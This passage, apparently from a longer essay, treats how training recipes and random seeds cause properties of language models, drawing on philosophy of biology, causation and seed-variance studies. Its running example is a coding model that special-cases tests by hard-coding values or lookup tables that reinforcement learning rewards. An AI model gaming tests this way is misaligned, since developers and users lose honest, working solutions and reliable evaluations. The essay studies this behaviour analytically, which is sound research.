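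Suppose that pretraining accounts for the 60 in the example. In 60 of 100 seeds, the pretrained model already copies values out of test files, and it continues to under either recipe. In the other 40, it starts without the habit, and reinforcement learning instills it in 30 of them if copying is rewarded and in none if it isn't. The selection effect then has three correct values, depending on what is held fixed. Redrawing the whole run gives 0.30. If the developer keeps one pretrained model and redraws only the reinforcement learning, the effect is zero for a model that already had the habit and averages 30/40 = 0.75 for models that did not.

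The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that no major interpretation of probability escapes the reference class problem, and that conditional probability is the basic notion. On this view, special-casing has a prevalence only relative to a given architecture, data and reward, and to whether pretraining is redrawn or held fixed. The best class would be so uniform that no way of dividing it would change the frequency of P. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data and computation, because the requirement covers every possible division. If everything is held fixed, including the seed, the class shrinks to one run and the prevalence is either 0 or 1.

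It seems best to choose the class of runs based on the decision being made. A developer choosing a reward for an existing pretrained model should hold that model fixed. A developer who wants to know whether the recipe is safe to use for the next model should let pretraining vary. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, moved from a narrow class to a wider one. He first compared eight pairs of model copies that all began at a single checkpoint. He then repeated the comparison from independently trained starting models, counting each starting model as one observation.

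### A population that nobody trained

The causal claim rests on a population of runs, nearly all of which will never happen. Statisticians have faced a similar concern about imagined populations for a century. *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) treats any set of data as a random sample from a "hypothetical infinite population". Fisher explained that a die's one-in-six chance of landing on five refers to an infinite number of imagined throws with the die in its original condition, so it does not matter that a real die would wear out.

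One complaint is that nobody can sample from things that don't exist. Another is that the same data could have come from many imagined populations, which is the reference class problem again. Fisher accepted that researchers must keep asking, "Of what population is this a random sample?" He answered that the population is everything the same "matrix of causal conditions" would produce. After comments from the mathematician William Burnside, he granted in his 1925 paper *Theory of statistical estimation* that the idea "requires a more precise logical specification".

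We can give that specification better for training runs than for most subjects. If the seed is a 32-bit number, the population has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, members, which can be listed, unlike Fisher's infinite throws. The causal conditions are a set of files and machines, and on deterministic hardware they determine what each seed would produce. Anyone with enough compute can pick a seed at random, run the training, and see the result.

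Gradient steps in this model's own run, or its pretraining, caused it to special-case. Runs that never happened don't cause anything, and the prevalence of special-casing across possible runs didn't cause this model to do it either. That prevalence describes what the training program tends to produce. The program makes claims about other seeds true, just as the toy's filter determined what a round green marble would have done.

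The possible runs are a population only in the statistician's sense. They don't reproduce, so they don't meet Lewontin's conditions, and selection can't take place among them.

### Removing the benefit and nothing else

The severed condition is easy to define but hard to build. In the reward example from the first section, hard-coded attempts receive a reward of 1 and general solutions receive 0.4 on average. Giving every hard-coded attempt 0.4 would remove the advantage, but giving it 0 would make training select *against* hard-coding. Suppose that the prevalence of hard-coding falls from 90 of 100 seeds to 60 when its reward is 0.4, and to 5 when its reward is 0. The selection effect is 0.30, since the drop of 0.85 also includes the effect of a penalty.

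Even the payment of 0.4 doesn't stay neutral. Once the model's general solutions pass 80% of the time, hard-coding at 0.4 is a losing option, so the developer would have to keep adjusting the payment. Average reward at the start also falls, from 0.7 to 0.4. And something has to recognize the hard-coded attempts. If the detector sometimes misfires on honest programs, the severed condition changes their reward as well. (Experiments that change the objective have to deal with all of this.)

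Animal psychologists had a way to remove the benefit of a behavior while keeping the rewards the same. In the learned-helplessness experiments, one dog could end its electric shocks by pressing a panel. Its "yoked" partner received shocks of the same number and length whatever it did. Schulz applied this design to copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in a game where each play consists of two answers, each either A or B. One copy was usually rewarded for answering B and then A. Another copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its answers.

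Both copies in each pair received the same rewards, but their behavior soon diverged. Over eight pairs, the copies in control of the rewards gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their twins gave them in 634. The twins drifted toward answering A twice because starting with B carried a small penalty. Schulz wanted to know whether control over rewards makes a model learn a new task faster later. The copies with control learned it faster in all eight pairs, but some of the advantage could have come from the different answers the copies had practiced. So in a second experiment he fixed the answers of both copies in advance, and the copies whose rewards followed their answers still learned the new task faster.

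Fixing the answers suited Schulz's question, but it would be a mistake in most tests of selection. Reward strengthens special-casing partly by making the model try it more often, which leads to more rewarded attempts and further updates. Because these extra attempts are part of how selection works, a severed condition that held them fixed would remove some of the effect under study. "All else" therefore has to mean everything that doesn't result from P's benefit, and deciding what that includes takes some knowledge of how the benefit operates.

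Deleting a clause from the objective and retraining can also be a poor test. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes an agent that has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole and, if it steps on a certain square, must later visit a reset square. Two eight-move routes satisfy all the rules, one by visiting both squares and the other by avoiding the first. If a researcher drops the reset rule and retrains, both routes still earn full reward, so an agent that switches routes may only have broken the tie differently. Bacchiani proves more generally that, if reward depends only on satisfying the rules, any policy that satisfies the stricter rules with certainty is also optimal under the looser ones.

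This result undermines a comparison between one run and one retrained run. It is less of a problem for a comparison of prevalence across many seeds, because random tie-breaking should average out. A consistent shift in prevalence would show that the deleted clause affected where training ended up, even though the optimum hadn't moved. But unchanged prevalence wouldn't be enough to conclude that the clause never mattered.

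An unchanged prevalence is also ambiguous because more than one cause may be enough to produce the property. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns researchers who study the insides of networks that counterfactual tests systematically miss causes when several similar ones produce the same effect at once. Suppose that the visible tests and a reward model both favor lookup tables, and that either would be enough to establish the habit. Removing only one of their contributions changes nothing, because the other still rewards special-casing. To remove the benefit, the developer has to know about both contributions and remove them together.

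Pretraining can hide the effect of reward in the same way, and in that case no change to the reward will reveal it. Suppose every pretrained model special-cases on 20% of tasks and would stay at that rate if reward didn't encourage special-casing, while reward that does encourage it raises the rate to 90%. With a threshold of 5%, every seed has P under both recipes, so the selection effect is zero. Averaging the rate over seeds, as Sellam and colleagues did with their bias score, would give an effect of 0.70.

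## From many possible runs to one actual checkpoint

In the example with 100 seeds, rewarding special-casing raised the number of special-casing models from 60 to 90. These numbers describe a training recipe and may not explain why one particular checkpoint special-cases, just as smoking statistics may not explain one patient's cancer. Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar question since the 1980s, when Sober claimed that natural selection never explains why an individual organism has one trait rather than another.

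### Good readers in a classroom

Sober's example was a classroom that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, does. Sam already read at that level when he arrived, and he would read just as well if he had not been admitted.

Sober thought that natural selection resembles the admission rule. In his view, only inheritance and development can explain why an individual, such as Amadi the zebra, has a trait. Philosophers call this the Negative View. Witteveen (2019) defends it with another example in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*. Rose always has blue-eyed partners because she prefers them, but her preference doesn't explain why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes.

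Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, rejects Sober's Negative View but shows that one simple argument against it fails. The argument is that selection for a trait helps explain why an animal's ancestors reproduced, their reproduction helps explain why the animal exists, and whatever explains why it exists helps explain its traits. By the same reasoning, one could explain a person's opposable thumbs by pointing out that an appendix helped the person's ancestors survive. The mistake is to treat reasons why the animal exists as reasons why it has one trait *rather than another*.

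Karen Neander gave a better reply. She argued that Sober treated selection as a mere sieve. Selection also affects which new variants arise, because it builds complex traits in steps, much as Arthur's lock keeps each wheel that shows the right letter. Suppose a trait needs two mutations, and the second occurs in one in a million births. If ten newborns in each generation have the first mutation, the two will occur together about once in 100,000 generations. If selection spreads the first mutation until a million newborns in each generation have it, the two will occur together about once a generation. Neander concluded that selection helps explain why the trait exists, and therefore why each individual with the trait has it.

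Defenders of the Negative View can accept that selection helps explain why the trait exists. But they deny that different selection would have given *this* animal a different trait, because this animal would never have been born and other animals would have lived instead. That argument relies on origin essentialism, the doctrine that an organism could not have had different parents. Critics such as Matthen object that a scientific account of selection should not depend on everyday intuitions about identity.

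Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, argues that the critics need a theory of identity too. Anyone who says that the same animal would have had another trait must say what makes the imagined animal the same one. To show that not every answer is acceptable, he considers a bad explanation: he got to work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he woke up that morning. In the imagined alternative, he dies in his sleep, and security footage of his colleague Charlotte walking in at 9:30 is taken as proof that he arrived then.

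Ordinary counterfactuals avoid this absurdity through continuity. In "If I had trained harder, I might have finished that half-marathon," the imagined runner shares a past with the speaker. But if selection had been different for many generations, the imagined history would have diverged from the real one before any of the animals in question were born. No animal in it shares a past with this one, so continuity can't show which of them, if any, is the same animal.

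Helgeson seems right that critics of the Negative View can't reject origin essentialism without offering an alternative, though this doesn't prove the view. Witteveen adds that critics would have to show that a change in selection could cause this very animal to be born to different parents.

### Choosing a release and changing the weights

These philosophers wrote about organisms, so applying their arguments to trained models is an extension. The results differ depending on whether a developer is choosing among finished runs or training a model.

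Choosing among finished runs works like the classroom example. Suppose that 30% of seeds produce a special-casing model, and that these models always pass more of the developer's tests than the others. The developer trains ten models from different seeds and releases the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the ten is a special-casing model is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so the released model will almost certainly be one, even though most runs don't produce one.

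The release rule explains why special-casing is so common among released models. But suppose the developer releases the checkpoint from seed 4. That checkpoint special-cased before anyone compared scores, and would have done so even if it had never been released. "Why does the released model special-case?" can be a question about whichever model the developer releases or about the seed 4 weights, and the release rule is a good answer only to the first. The difference matters for what to do next, because a different release rule would have given users a different model without changing the one from seed 4.

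Gradient steps change a single set of weights over time, so they are more like Sam's reading lessons than like the admission rule. If an imagined run departs from the actual one at step 5,000, both runs have the same model until then. So the sentence "This model would have lacked the habit" makes sense in the same way as the sentence about the half-marathon.

The Negative View is compatible with this. Witteveen discusses a scenario from the philosopher Tim Lewens in which an individual develops a trait normally only if enough other members of its species have a certain trait. Selection maintains the number of those members, so it helps explain why the individual has its own trait. Witteveen counts this as a developmental explanation, which the Negative View allows. Rewards also act on a model while it is developing, so a defender of the Negative View can agree that they explain the model's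 habits.

The phrase "this model" becomes less clear the earlier the imagined run departs from the actual one:

| What differs in the imagined run | What the two runs share | Does "this model" still refer to something? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward, from midway through reinforcement learning | Pretraining and some reinforcement learning | Yes |
| The reward, from the start of reinforcement learning | The whole pretrained model | Yes |
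| The training data, from step zero | The random initial weights | Arguably |
| The seed or the architecture, from step zero | No weights | Only by stipulation |

The third row is the hard one. Random initial weights contain no knowledge or habits, and Helgeson thinks that everyday judgments about people rely on psychological as well as physical continuity. But it makes sense to say that a woman would have spoken another language if a family abroad had adopted her at birth, so a little shared history may be enough.

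One could stipulate that the same seed always gives the same model, even under different recipes. The notation P(s, a) in effect assumes this, since it is used to compare what seed s produces under different recipes. If the hardware is deterministic, the stipulation makes the comparison definite, but it doesn't establish that the resulting models are the same one. A developer can usually avoid the question of identity by asking which checkpoint a changed recipe would have produced and whether that checkpoint would have had the habit.

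The biological dispute applies fully when developers build new models from old ones. Suppose a company uses the checkpoint from seed 4 as the base for its next model, which inherits the habit. If the company had used seed 7's checkpoint instead, would the result have been the same model without the habit, or a different model? The company could describe both histories completely and still not have an answer.

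### What usually happens and what happened this time

"Rewarding lookup tables causes special-casing" is a general causal claim about a kind of training, whereas "the rewards in this run caused this checkpoint to special-case" is a singular causal claim about particular events. Comparing how often models special-case under two training recipes gives evidence for the general claim. It also puts bounds on the probability of necessity, but it can't show whether a particular model would have learned to special-case without the extra reward.

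For example, suppose that pretraining with seed 42 happens to produce a model that special-cases in every attempt it makes during reinforcement learning. All its attempts earn the same reward, so no update makes special-casing more likely. The recipe favors special-casing in general, and this checkpoint special-cases, but the habit came from pretraining.

Conversely, the rewards in one run can cause a property that the recipe generally discourages. A developer might penalize lookup tables with a detector that makes special-casing rarer across seeds. In one run, the detector might miss the first few lookup tables, which then receive high rewards that establish the habit.

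Philosophers also disagree about whether a recipe can explain a rare result. Sober reviews the dispute in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. Carl Hempel held that a hypothesis can't explain an outcome if it gives that outcome a probability below one half, while Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey thought it could explain even a very improbable one. If 3 of 100 seeds produce special-casing, Salmon and Jeffrey could say that the recipe explains why one of the three models special-cases. But the recipe doesn't seem to explain well why that model special-cases *rather than not*, because it makes not special-casing far more likely.

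### Two ways to explain the same checkpoint

A full record of the training run may not be the best explanation of the checkpoint it produced. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) questions the assumption that a more detailed explanation is always better. In one example, a sealed glass cracks when the water in it boils. A very detailed explanation would identify the molecule that struck the glass where the crack began, but if that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the glass. Explaining the crack by saying that the water was boiling leaves out the molecule but conveys that the glass was going to crack anyway.

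Brigandt, in *Different Types of Explanation across Biological Fields*, lists actual-sequence and robust-process explanations among the types biologists use. An actual-sequence explanation traces the particular events that led to an outcome. A robust-process explanation identifies something that would have led to the same outcome through many different sequences. Sterelny (1996), in *Explanatory pluralism in evolutionary biology*, argues that higher-level explanations sometimes preserve information about causes or counterfactuals that a lower-level account would lose. He considers this central to understanding explanations of traits as adaptations.

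Both kinds of explanation can be true of the coding model. The actual-sequence explanation might be that batch 212 contained three hard-coded attempts, all three passed, and the resulting update made hard-coding common enough to appear in nearly every later batch. The robust-process explanation is that hard-coding passes weak tests more often than honest programming does, so most runs eventually develop the habit. If that is right, deleting those three attempts would only have delayed the habit, and the developer should fix the tests. If few other seeds lead to the habit, no robust process produced it, and the events in batch 212 may be the best explanation available.

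A robust-process explanation of a particular checkpoint requires both high prevalence and that the process actually produced the result in that run. If someone hits the glass with a hammer while the water is boiling, the hammer breaks it, even though the boiling water would have cracked it a minute later. Similarly, the weak tests in seed 42 would probably have led to special-casing, but pretraining had already produced it.

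### Backup causes

The hammer also breaks the simplest test for causes, which is to ask whether the outcome would still have happened without them. The glass would have cracked without the hammer, yet the hammer broke it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* distinguishes two ways in which this test can fail, using a standard example from philosophy:

- In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have been enough to break it. Taking away one rock changes nothing, so the test wrongly counts neither as a cause.
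- In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, but hers was the rock that broke it.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* is about components of finished networks, where researchers have already found preemption. Language models contain "backup heads", which contribute little until a researcher disables the components that normally do the job. The evidence for overdetermination is weaker. As of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to an effect, their contributions usually add up, so each can be detected separately.

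The same structures could arise among the causes of a habit during training. Suppose weak tests cause a model to learn special-casing by step 2,000 of a 10,000-step run. With sound tests, the model would still have learned it, but not until step 6,000, because the reward model gives short programs higher scores. Both final checkpoints would have the habit, so comparing them would suggest that the weak tests made no difference. Comparing the runs at step 4,000 would show that they did, because only the run with weak tests would have the habit by then.

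Timing doesn't help when two causes act together, as in the earlier case of visible tests and a reward model that both favored lookup tables. After removing both, a developer could restore one at a time. If the habit returns each time, each cause is sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* similarly recommends switching a component on where it is normally inactive, as well as disabling it where it is active.

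With seed 42, the habit of special-casing came from pretraining, and the weak tests were a backup. Neither simple counterfactual shows this. If the reward had not favored special-casing, the model would have kept the habit from pretraining, and if pretraining had not produced the habit, the weak tests probably would have. How often the tests produce the habit with other seeds doesn't change where it came from in this run. People seem to judge physical cases the same way. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, describes experiments with simulated collisions in which people gave the preempting cause the highest possible rating and the preempted cause zero, regardless of how often each cause occurred in general.

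Birch uses overdetermination to attack the Negative View, because its defenders rely on the simple test. If leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris both keep him from reaching Paris, neither passes the test, but both belong in the explanation. He prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to take the most plausible story in which the other outcome happens and find the actual events that would have had to be different. Those events must also belong to a correct explanation of what happened. Both the leaves and the strike qualify.

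The most plausible scenario in which an animal lacks a trait often includes different selection, so Birch concludes that selection can help explain the trait. Witteveen objects that selection only determines whether the animal exists, while mutation and inheritance determine what it is like. That objection doesn't apply to gradient steps, because the weights exist whatever the reward is. Strevens's procedure also gives a sensible result for seed 42. The most plausible scenario in which that model doesn't special-case would include sound tests as well as different pretraining. But the weak tests aren't part of what actually produced the habit, so only pretraining helps explain it.

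### The objective, the seed and "the" cause

In most runs, a habit depends on both the objective and the seed. Suppose a model trained with seed 17 special-cases, but would not have done so with seed 18, or if special-casing had brought no extra reward. By the simple test, the reward and the seed are both causes. People who say that training selected for special-casing are referring only to the reward.

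In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. For a checkpoint, that history includes the reward and the seed. Woodward recounts that Lewis had no interest in how people single out one cause as "the" cause, a practice he called "invidious discrimination". Psychologists have since found regular patterns in how people make this choice. When two factors are both needed for an effect, people tend to pick the less common one, or the one that violates a rule. For example, they blame a fire on lightning rather than dry leaves. If a factor is always present, as oxygen nearly always is on Earth, they may not call it a cause at all.

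These patterns explain why the answer for a model depends on the comparison. Every run of one recipe uses the same reward, so the reward is a background condition, like oxygen in a fire, and can't explain why seed 17's model special-cases and seed 18's doesn't. If a developer instead compares the actual run with one that used the same seed but better tests, the reward differs. A developer may also single out the weak tests because using them broke a rule of good practice, which no choice of seed does.

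One of the purposes Woodward considers that singling out a cause might serve is to identify the best place to intervene, and this gives a developer a reason to choose one cause over another. If 90 of 100 seeds have the habit under the actual recipe and 60 would have it without the benefit of special-casing, a new seed has only a 10% chance of giving a model without the habit. Removing the benefit as well raises that to 40%. If the counts were 95 and 5, those chances would be 5% and 95%, and it would be reasonable to call the objective the cause. If only 3 of 100 seeds had the habit under the actual recipe, a new seed alone would nearly always give a model without it.

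In the original example, the case for calling the objective *the* cause is weak, because most of the special-casing models would have had the habit anyway. If they got it from pretraining, changing pretraining could affect the habit more than changing the reward would.

Blaming the seed is also less informative than blaming the reward. Nothing about the number 17 favors special-casing, so blaming the seed means only that some of the run's random choices mattered, without identifying them. To identify them, a developer would have to examine the run itself, perhaps looking for something like the three lucky attempts in batch 212. Changing the seed would also produce a different model, whereas further training under a better reward might remove the habit from the existing one.

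## What recurs and what varies across seeds

A developer who suspects that a property is an accident of the seed can retrain the model with new seeds and see whether the property comes back. This is rarely affordable at frontier scale, but researchers have retrained smaller models many times, and some properties came back much more reliably than others. The strength of their evidence depends partly on how many seeds they used.

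### How much a few seeds can show

Suppose a developer trains five models from five seeds, and all five special-case their tests. The prevalence could still be well below 100%. If it is p, the chance of getting five out of five is p⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.55. So, at the usual 95% confidence level, five out of five rules out only a prevalence below 0.55. When all of n runs have a property, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n):

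| Runs, all with the property | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.89 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A single released checkpoint belongs in the top row, so its special-casing is compatible with a recipe that produces the habit in only one seed out of twenty. Exceptions also weaken the evidence considerably. If four runs out of five show the habit, the lower bound on the share of seeds that produce it is just 0.34.

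It is equally hard to show that a recipe doesn't produce a habit. If one seed in ten produces it, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will have it. A developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

These bounds assume that the developer chose the property before looking at the runs. Suppose there are 1,000 possible quirks, each of which appears in 1% of seeds. A typical checkpoint will have about ten of them, and a tester looking for oddities will find some and count each as appearing in one run out of one. The remedy is to exclude the run where the quirk was found and count how often it appears in fresh seeds.

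Comparing two recipes takes more runs. A developer using a standard test and separate seeds for each recipe would need about 32 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.90 and 0.60 in the earlier example. Many seed studies of language models have used ten or fewer runs.

### Similar scores, different answers

In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from different seeds. The copies got similar scores on an ordinary test set but generalized very differently to unfamiliar kinds of sentences. The MultiBERTs, 25 BERT models pretrained from different seeds, extended the comparison to pretraining. In 2022, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification, meaning that a training recipe can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other inputs. Researchers have since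 pretrained GPT-style models from different seeds and compared the runs at many points during training.

Training was largely stable across the 50 runs of van der Wal and colleagues. With two exceptions, models of the same size got similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. They agreed less on individual answers. By the end of training, two seeds typically scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each model spreads its answers evenly over four options, a score of 0.5 means the two give the same answer to about 62% of the questions, compared with 25% by chance. So a model's overall score would probably recur with a new seed, but its particular mistakes are much less certain to recur.

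The two exceptions were both among the ten runs of the largest model, with 410 million weights. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy fell. Statistics of their weights began to differ from those of the other eight runs long before their test scores did. This was of little use as a warning, however, because van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final performance until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were over. With only two failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 4% or as high as 51%.

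Some apparent variation between seeds comes from the tests. Measures of gender bias varied a lot between these runs, but van der Wal and colleagues suspected that the measures were unreliable, partly because some of the tests were small. A researcher can check this by giving each checkpoint two sets of questions about the same trait. If a checkpoint's two scores differ as much as the scores of different seeds do, the seeds may not differ in that trait.

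Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-word probabilities of five of the ten seeds at each size. They used KL divergence to measure how far apart the models were, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every word.
2. From step 16 to step 256, the models became much more alike as they learned how common each word is.
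3. From step 256 to step 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use context.
4. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

The models kept getting better at prediction even while their predictions diverged. This is possible because different imperfect predictions can have the same loss. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to come next. Two models that each give both words a probability of 20% agree, and each has an average loss of 1.61. Later, one gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%, and the other does the reverse. Both losses have fallen to 0.86, but the models now disagree.

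By the end of training, the seeds largely agreed on common words and on function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they disagreed more than they had before training. A trait that depends on rare situations might therefore vary more between seeds than average performance does. The evidence is limited, though, because these models had at most 410 million weights and the text sample contained only 4,662 words and word pieces.

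Models with over a billion weights vary too. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights from eight seeds. Scores differed by up to 4 percentage points on a test of predicting a passage's last word, and by up to 9 points on a test of finding facts in a document. Scores still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Van der Wal and colleagues were comparing models of very different sizes, so the stability they reported is compatible with these results. Allen-Zhu wanted to compare architectures whose scores differ by about 2 points, and changing the seed alone can produce a difference that large.

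Researchers repeat training runs less often as models grow. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial data improves models with up to 7 billion weights. They used three seeds for one comparison, at 3 billion weights, and a single run for each of their other configurations. Their main warm-up task raised average scores by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training data. That consistency partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs, because nine lucky runs are unlikely. It supports a claim about the warm-up in general, but the result for any one combination could still be luck.

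A model can have one trait that is stable across seeds and another that varies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion weights that was fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, its accuracy varied more than it did under any change to the data or recipe in the experiments. Yet all three versions wrote all their reasoning in Greek, at average lengths between 132 and 152 words. The paper estimates that detecting its largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed.

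### When runs fall into two groups

Averages and error bars work well when most runs land near the average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found skills for which most runs don't. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't.

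In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every such example in the training data. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule correctly gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the second, simpler rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

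Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds of each model and tested them on sentences that distinguish the rules. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule just as thoroughly.

Suppose that 70 of 100 six-layer runs score 100% and the other 30 score 0%. Their average is 70%, about the same as for the three-layer models, but no six-layer model scores near 70%. The standard deviation is 46 points, so reporting "70% ± 46" would give a range that extends above 100% and would not show that the runs fall into two groups.

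The average also doesn't show how a change in the recipe affected individual runs. If the average rises from 70% to 80%, every model may have improved a little, or ten more runs in a hundred may have learned the right rule while the rest stayed the same. A developer with one checkpoint needs to know which happened, because in the second case the new recipe would probably have made no difference to that checkpoint.

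When outcomes fall into two groups, equally good recipes can show very different results by chance if each is run with only a few seeds. Suppose two recipes each succeed half the time, and a researcher trains three seeds of each. There is a 22% chance that one recipe will have at least two more successes than the other, a difference of at least 67 percentage points in success rate.

Zhao and colleagues used these splits to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose 45% of runs succeed at one model size and 55% succeed at the next. The most common outcome switches from failure to success, but the chance of success rises by only ten points. Someone who trains one model of each size will see a breakthrough 30% of the time, a collapse 20% of the time, and no change otherwise. In a counting task, performance jumped suddenly with model size for one seed and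 improved steadily for another.

Scoring rules can also make seeds appear to fall into two groups. When a sum with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure, a small difference in skill can look like a large one. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with loss, which changes smoothly, and still found separate groups. Loss on the ordinary training text formed a single cluster across 80 seeds, so the splits were specific to certain skills.

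The 5% cutoff used so far for special-casing has the same problem, because it sorts models into two groups even if their rates are spread evenly from 0% to 10%. A developer should look at the rates before choosing a cutoff.

It isn't clear how often large models split this way. For their largest experiments, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models that other developers had pretrained, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and trained the models further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the data, some of the copies with half a billion weights relearned the answer format and others scored near zero. The copies with 1.5 billion weights all relearned it. But the copies in each set of 80 shared most of their pretrained weights, so results might vary more if all of pretraining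 were repeated with different seeds.

More capacity removed the split in the multiple-choice experiment but created it in the grammar experiment. This is probably because the smaller Qwen models could only just relearn the format, whereas the grammar models could learn either of two complete solutions, and the question examples fit both. Even when all the other sentences in the training data favored the correct rule, some runs learned the simpler one. Two motives that earn the same reward are more like the two grammar rules, so a larger model would not necessarily make the outcome more predictable.

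### A mistake that nine runs shared

A temporary mistake can recur as reliably as a skill. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested models on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Early in training, Pythia models come to give the repeated name, "John", the higher probability, and their accuracy at choosing between the two names falls below 50% before recovering to nearly 100%. In the model where Dahiya and Blondin checked, prediction of ordinary text kept improving throughout the dip.

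All nine other runs of the 160-million-weight model had the dip, with accuracy at the lowest point ranging from 15% to 36%. If these were nine independent draws of the whole seed, the lower bound on the dip's prevalence would be 0.72. But only three of the runs changed the whole seed, and three out of three gives a bound of 0.37. Three others changed only the data order, and three changed only the initial weights. The dip also appeared at other model sizes, which makes it more likely that the cause is something the recipes share.

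Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to attention heads, components that let a model draw information from selected earlier words as it processes each word. In the original model, heads that copy the repeated name were already active at the lowest point of the dip, but the head that later suppresses this name was directing less than 1% of its attention to the name's second appearance. A thousand steps later, that share had reached 85% and accuracy was recovering. When Dahiya and Blondin put the fully trained suppressing head's weights into the early model, the early model's preference moved about a third of the way toward that of the fully trained model.

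They didn't repeat this analysis of heads on the nine runs, but they did examine two GPT-2 models from separate training runs. In both, information about the repetition was harmful before suppression developed, though a different head did the suppressing in each.

The dip hurt performance on this task, so a property can evidently recur in every run without having helped the model at the task where it appears.

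### The same job in different heads

Some differences between seeds are only differences in labeling. Heads in the same layer start with random weights from the same distribution, so head 3 is as likely as head 5 to develop a given function. Swapping the two heads, along with their connections, would not change the model's outputs. If every run develops one suppressing head in a layer of eight, two runs will have it in the same position only one time in eight, even if the heads work identically.

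*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes six models with 51 million weights each, trained from different seeds on simple stories and a task that required retrieving a key from earlier in the text. All six learned the task, each with different heads. In one model, disabling four heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while disabling the heads that another seed's model used had no effect. So the heads matter within each model, but their different positions don't show that the six models solved the task in different ways.

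What an attention head does can be more consistent across seeds than its position in the model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous word in small Pythia models. Across seeds, these heads appeared at about the same time, around step 1,000, but in different positions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four seeds of a small model had very similar large-scale structure, with some differences that the paper does not explain.

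Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided the labeling problem in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* by comparing what heads attend to. They trained 26 kinds of small language model, with 50 seeds for most and 5 for the largest. For each head in a model, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other models, then averaged these similarities into a score. A score of 1 means that all the other runs contain a head with an identical pattern.

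In one eight-layer model, the average stability score for attention heads was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the instability was greater in deeper models. In the later layers of deep models, the unstable heads tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer.

Even two unrelated heads will have some similarity, because attention patterns never contain negative numbers and a head can't attend to later words. Choosing the best match out of eight raises the score further. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a head's function recurs, and the differences between layers are more informative than the scores themselves. A form of weight decay also made heads considerably more consistent across seeds, so a circuit that varies under one optimizer may recur under another.

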